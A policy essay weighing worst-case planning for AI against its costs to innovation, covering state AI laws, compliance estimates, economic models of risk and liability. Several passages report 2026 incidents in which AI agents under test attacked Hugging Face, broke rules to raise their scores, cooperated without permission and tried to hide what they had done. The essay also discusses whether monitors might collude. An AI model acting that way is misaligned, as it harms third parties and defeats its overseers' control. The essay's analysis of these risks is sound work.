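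In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compared it with the asteroid 2024 YR4, which was always going to either hit Earth or miss it. But the comparison is a poor reason to neglect the risk, because astronomers rightly issued a warning about YR4 before they knew whether it would hit. With AI, people may not find out whether a superintelligent system can be controlled until someone has built one.

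The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the "speculative" category and the forecast of slow adoption. It also denies that people could safely control advanced AI without alignment, which means ensuring that AI reliably has the intended goals. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that a technology can be unprecedented even if its effects are gradual at first. But it suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right, because strong defences matter more when a technology is unusually dangerous.

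### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagined telling a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They predicted that people would immediately shut it down and redesign it if it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke rules in pursuit of a goal, but OpenAI let their test continue after the alert in June. The attack also did not depend on the slow process of adoption, because the agents were still in testing and no customer was using them.

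Agents have also become better at working alone. In May 2026, Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in fees. A post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised Google for leaving out important details, but accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to the attack in September. They admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because its progress is so uneven. They now think AI agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and they want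 urgent action.

Their new proposals are more specific to AI than "general resilience" suggests. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies run themselves and much more work on control, meaning ways to constrain and monitor an agent whose goals may be wrong. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that more capable agents will need better ones.

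They still defend their broader view, partly because the agents' misbehaviour became public while it was far from causing serious harm, which is some evidence that warnings will come early. But they also observe that the agents were bad at hiding what they had done. People are most likely to catch clumsy agents, so these cases can't show how often agents hide misbehaviour successfully.

Barak's optimism has a similar limit. He argues that when current models misbehave, they usually do so in pursuit of their assigned task, so a separate AI monitor is unlikely to join in. The Hugging Face agents do seem to have misbehaved in pursuit of better scores, but hundreds of them also cooperated without permission. Because they had similar tasks, the attack does not show that a monitor with different instructions would have joined them, but it is a reason to test Barak's assumption before relying on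 it.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Of these, speed matters most for resilience. If dangerous abilities take twenty years to arrive, hospitals and power companies can strengthen their systems as they replace old equipment. If they arrive in two years, a government will have to depend more on restrictions and emergency plans while that work is unfinished.

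### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Another argument for general resilience is that planning for extinction takes attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation and job losses. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about attention in three online survey experiments with about 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.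 Whichever headlines they read, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against a simple trade-off in public concern. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it to argue that such worries usually add to one another. Hoes concludes more cautiously, in a University of Zurich statement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

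They also could not measure what governments do. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on a superintelligence bill cannot spend that month on discrimination in hiring. To find out whether planning for catastrophic risks displaces work on present harms, researchers would have to compare budgets, committee hours and laws before and after those risks became a higher priority. The answer probably depends on the level of commitment, since a small planning team would take far less of a legislature's time than a ban. Some spending would help with both problems, such as funding investigators who can examine a biased hiring system as well as a runaway agent.

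Warnings about extinction may also be a weak way to win support for preparation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public action. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that concern rises more when the subject is closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. The test predates the incidents of 2026, and concern in a survey is not the same as political support. Still, a minister who wants money for backup generators may win more support by talking about blackouts than about extinction.

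## How much innovation does worst-case planning cost?

A government can look up the price of backup generators, but the losses from slowing AI are much harder to estimate because most of them would be products and discoveries that nobody has made yet. This difficulty matters most for restrictions on development, where the only estimates come from economic models and historical comparisons.

| Level of commitment | Who pays directly | Who else might lose | Evidence on the cost |
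|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess the risk | Taxpayers, and large developers if the law makes them assess and report | Almost nobody | Rough estimates of staff time |
| 2. Build the ability to respond | Taxpayers | Other public services that wanted the money | Ordinary budgets, though much of the spending also serves other emergencies |
| 3. Write and rehearse plans | Taxpayers, and companies whose staff take part | Almost nobody | Mostly salaries |
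| 4. Grant legal powers with triggers | Large developers, which must maintain shutdown controls and could lose revenue | Customers and investors | Guesses, and the experience of June 2026 |
| 5. Restrict development in advance | All developers above the threshold | Everyone who would have gained from faster progress | Economic models with assumed inputs |

### What the paperwork costs

The existing laws on frontier models mostly require large developers to assess risks and report on them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed California's law at length before it passed, but did not estimate what companies would spend to comply. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and many rivals already followed. If so, the extra cost to those companies should be small, though Anthropic supported the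 bill and had a reason to present it as easy to comply with.

One of the few estimates of the work New York's RAISE Act would create comes from a critic. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both reserve their main duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). At $100 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $281,000, which is less than 0.06% of annual revenue for even the smallest of these developers.

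Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and these concern a stricter June 2025 draft of New York's law that required regular outside audits. The state has since brought the law much closer to California's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that developers do not yet face the substantial extra burden that opponents of state AI laws predicted.

Official estimates are not much firmer. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter. It expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade associations said this was far too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025) reports estimates from three chatbots of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. Rinehart thinks officials tend to underestimate such costs, but only one of the three estimates was much higher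 than the official one. A review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found large errors in both directions.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what developers of general-purpose models would pay to comply with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation that the model would fail the first time, and about €360,000 of documentation and quality management.

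| Computing used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had an interest in a low figure, and the final Act differs from the draft. But the group's assumptions were fairly cautious, and even ten times the estimated cost would be less than 1% of the investment in the largest model. Much of the cost is fixed, so it takes up about nineteen times as large a share of the smallest budget in the table as of the largest, which is why smaller developers worry more about regulation.

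A much higher figure, 17%, often appears in debates about the AI Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites it as a possible share of the total cost of an AI system. But *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the figure applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and that the European Commission's own estimate for those was 6–10%. Neither estimate covers the cost of the rules for frontier models.

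The number of companies a rule covers can matter more than how much work each must do. California's official estimate for a set of privacy risk assessments was 120 hours per business, about a third of the Commerce Department's figure for its reporting rule. But the privacy rule could apply to between 13,000 and 52,000 businesses, so its estimated first-year cost was between $89 million and $354 million. At the same average wage, the reporting rule's total of 5,000 hours would cost about $282,000.

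None of these estimates includes the cost of releasing a model later or not at all. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law raised the possibility of delayed or blocked releases, and it caused a much bigger fight.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have worked as follows:

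- **Before training.** The developer needed a safety protocol, protection against theft of the model and the ability to shut it down completely.
- **Before release.** The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* prohibited release if the risk of this was unreasonable, and the ban also covered modified versions.
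- **Afterwards.** Independent auditors would check the developer every year, and it would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.
- **Penalties.** If a model caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could pay up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for repeat offences.

The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and required companies that rent out large computer clusters to check whether a customer intended to train such a model. It combined assessment with a shutdown requirement and a restriction on release.

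OpenAI, Google, Meta and many technology investors opposed the California bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should regulate such risks instead. Meta and other supporters of open models objected that a developer might be held liable for what other people did with a model after downloading it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, warned that this liability would also hurt universities and small companies that build on open models. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

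Amendments had answered part of the complaint about open models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that by the time of the vote, the shutdown duty applied only to models that developers directly controlled. The release standard was a harder problem, because if a court might later decide that releasing an open-weight model had been an unreasonable risk, the developer's safest course was not to publish it.

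Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and gave three main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller, specialised ones turned out to be as dangerous. It ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even basic functions. It was also not based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. But Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

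The first reason is hard to reconcile with the worry about innovation, because a law that also covered small, specialised models would have reached many more companies, including those least able to afford compliance. The second reason makes sense for harms such as biased hiring decisions but less sense for catastrophic ones, because a model that explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework assistant. The third reason, the lack of evidence, was the strongest in 2024, and Newsom responded to it by commissioning a report from outside experts.

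### What the expert report changed

Li, who had opposed the bill, led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its June 2025 report recommended that, as a first step, companies disclose how they assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also favoured independent evaluation. The report compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had known about the dangers of smoking long before the public did.

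SB 53 turned part of this into law three months later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a narrower bill focused on the point when a developer deploys a model.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the state forbid a release? | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Must the developer be able to shut the model down? | Yes | No |
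| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10 million for a model with $100 million of computing costs | $1 million |

Legislators had further weakened SB 53 before passing it. They removed audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Business groups still complained that this was too much for a paperwork error. They also pointed out that the expert report had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies can build powerful models too. The Legislature kept its revenue threshold anyway, which spares small developers most of the cost but also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from the stricter duties.

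The new approach made the cost of compliance much more predictable, because a company can budget for reports but not for a future judgement that its model is too risky to release. In exchange, California gave up a power to stop a dangerous release. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much society would lose if a model's release were delayed.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, and brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The calculation then goes like this:

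1. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption. A 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption costs 6%. The gain is larger, so society should continue.
2. As people grow richer, they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, the 1% risk costs 10%, and society should stop.
3. Suppose doubling someone's income is worth the same to them however rich they already are. Society then reaches the stopping point after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as they do now. The chance that everyone has died by then is about one in three.

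If the risk is 2% a year, society loses 12% in the first year and gains only 10%, so it should not start. Jones says he made up both risks. The example shows that a difference in risk well within the range of expert disagreement can change the recommendation from 40 years of AI to none.

The assumption in the third step matters just as much. If doubling your income is worth only half as much once you are twice as rich, the stopping point comes after four and a half years at the 1% risk. By then, people would consume 57% more than now, and the total risk would be about 4%.

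In a second version, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth accepting. He also considers an AI that halves death rates and one that immediately gives people unlimited consumption.

| How much a doubling of income is worth | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same at any income | 35% | 57% | 93% |
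| Half as much for someone twice as rich | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| A quarter as much for someone twice as rich | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the lower two rows, longer lives justify far more risk than even unlimited wealth, because a rich person gains little from more money but a great deal from more years. So medical progress is probably the most valuable thing a restriction on AI could delay. If AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, delaying it by a year would lead to about 40 million more deaths worldwide. A one-year halt would have to lower the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point to save as many people now alive.

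That comparison is too favorable to AI, because new treatments need years of trials and a halt could exempt medical AI. The model also leaves out safety research, which Jones acknowledges might make it best to delay AI until the risk falls. And it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would consider extinction much worse.

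### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

A society can also choose how widely to use AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the industries that switched will be unable to switch back.

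In their worked example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and if it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average. Half the industries using it would be unable to stop, with yearly damage of one to five times their output. The best policy is to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others as time passes without harm. After 20 years without harm, the chance of a later disaster falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

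If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In this model, a better technology warrants a longer wait because it also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a few years' delay matters less when growth will be fast afterwards. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

Companies would adopt the technology too early because they would bear only part of the damage. The government could correct this with a tax in each industry equal to the expected harm to others, or bar the most dangerous industries from using the technology until it had a longer safety record.

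These timetables depend heavily on the assumption that society learns about the danger by waiting. If it can learn only by using AI, it learns less from a slow start, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest further research on experiments in a few industries. Their model also leaves out accidents during testing, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

In the model, fast adoption would be safer if worst-case planning made it easier to go back. For example, a hospital could more safely install an AI system early if its staff had practised working without it. In the 2.6% example, cutting the share of stuck industries from a half to a quarter would bring full adoption forward from about 43 years to about 34.

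### Permissionless innovation and the nuclear example

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, makes the best-known case against precaution in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with most harms after they appear. He argues that basing policy on the worst case may prevent the best case from happening. His model is the internet, which grew quickly in the 1990s under an American policy of light regulation.

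A related argument is that nobody can know in advance which innovations a restriction will prevent. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* notes that industry leaders in the 1970s doubted anyone would want a computer at home, and warns that regulators could make a similar mistake and shut people out of AI's most valuable uses. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any confident estimate of how much innovation a pause would prevent, including a low one.

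Thierer accepts restrictions when there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, so his disagreement with supporters of restrictions is largely about evidence. His approach works well when people can repair the harm and learn from it, but it offers little protection against a disaster that nobody survives.

Critics of precaution often point to nuclear power. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fuels that pollute the air, so rules that kept other plants from opening may have led to many deaths. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan closed its reactors, electricity prices rose and people used less heating. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimates that the resulting deaths in cold weather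 outnumbered those from the accident.

It is less clear that safety rules made nuclear power expensive in the first place. In a 2020 study of American construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987, though some of that supervision may have been a response to regulation. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. South Korea reported falling costs while repeatedly building similar reactors under its own safety regulation. American utilities had also begun cancelling reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, partly because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected.

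The nuclear record therefore supports a narrower warning, that a safety measure can kill people if it pushes them towards something more dangerous. An AI regulator would need to ask what people will use instead of a restricted model. If they will switch to a less safe one from abroad, the restriction could do harm even if its purpose is sound.

### Can preparation protect innovation?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) uses nuclear power to argue the other side, warning that an AI disaster could cause a public backlash like the one after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) therefore treats risk management as necessary for progress. It recommends that the government get better at spotting dangers, changing policy quickly and handling incidents.

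Most of its proposals belong to the first three levels of commitment. They include contingency plans, regular exercises, more money for the government's AI testing centre and better protection for whistleblowers. CNAS also proposes that officials design a compulsory testing scheme in advance, in case voluntary cooperation with the companies proves inadequate. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues for building the capacity to govern AI before anyone knows which rules AI will need.

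Three Mile Island is an imperfect example because of the earlier cancellations, but Japan's closures after Fukushima show that one accident can stop an industry across a whole country. Some AI companies are already preparing for the laws that might follow a catastrophe, so they evidently take the possibility seriously.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leads to a three-year ban on new models, and that preparation would halve that chance. Preparation would then save an expected 0.15 years, or about 55 days, so it would speed up AI development on average if it delayed new models by less than that in total. Exercises and contingency plans would cause far less delay than this. A six-month pause would cause more, so anyone who wanted one would have to justify it by the harm it prevented.

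A lack of rules also hurts companies and their customers by making it harder to plan. When the government cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, neither the company nor its customers had a published standard to plan around. A clear law would still have allowed shutdowns, but investors could have judged how likely they were, and hospitals could have insisted on a backup. The law would have to be clear, because one that forbade "unreasonable" risk without defining it could leave companies about as uncertain as they are with no law.

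### Liability and insurance

A government could make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of telling them what precautions to take. Harmless products would then face few delays. A company that expected to pay would look for the cheapest effective precautions, and it usually knows more about its own systems than a regulator does.

The approach weakens when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but bankruptcy limits the company's loss to $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $20 million a year to remove the danger, even though removing it would be worth fifty times that to society.

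Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap. If the developer had to carry $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would be close to $100 million a year. An insurer would want to inspect the company and might charge less for good security. But insurers would have no past AI catastrophes to base a price on. One faulty model could also lead thousands of customers to file claims on the same day, which could bankrupt the insurer too.

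The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all of them contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. If the damage exceeded that, Congress would have to decide who paid, so taxpayers and victims still bear part of the risk. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each a reason to worry about the others' safety.

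Some disasters would be too large to compensate, so the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI companies pay for the risk after smaller accidents, while the companies still exist. If an AI system did minor damage in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken. But the court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts would disagree about that, as they do now.

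Liability can also discourage useful inventions. Gans (2024) cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability might be extended. Some of the lost implants might have been dangerous, but patients presumably lost some good ones too. An AI developer facing unlimited claims might withhold a useful medical model even if no regulator had told it to.
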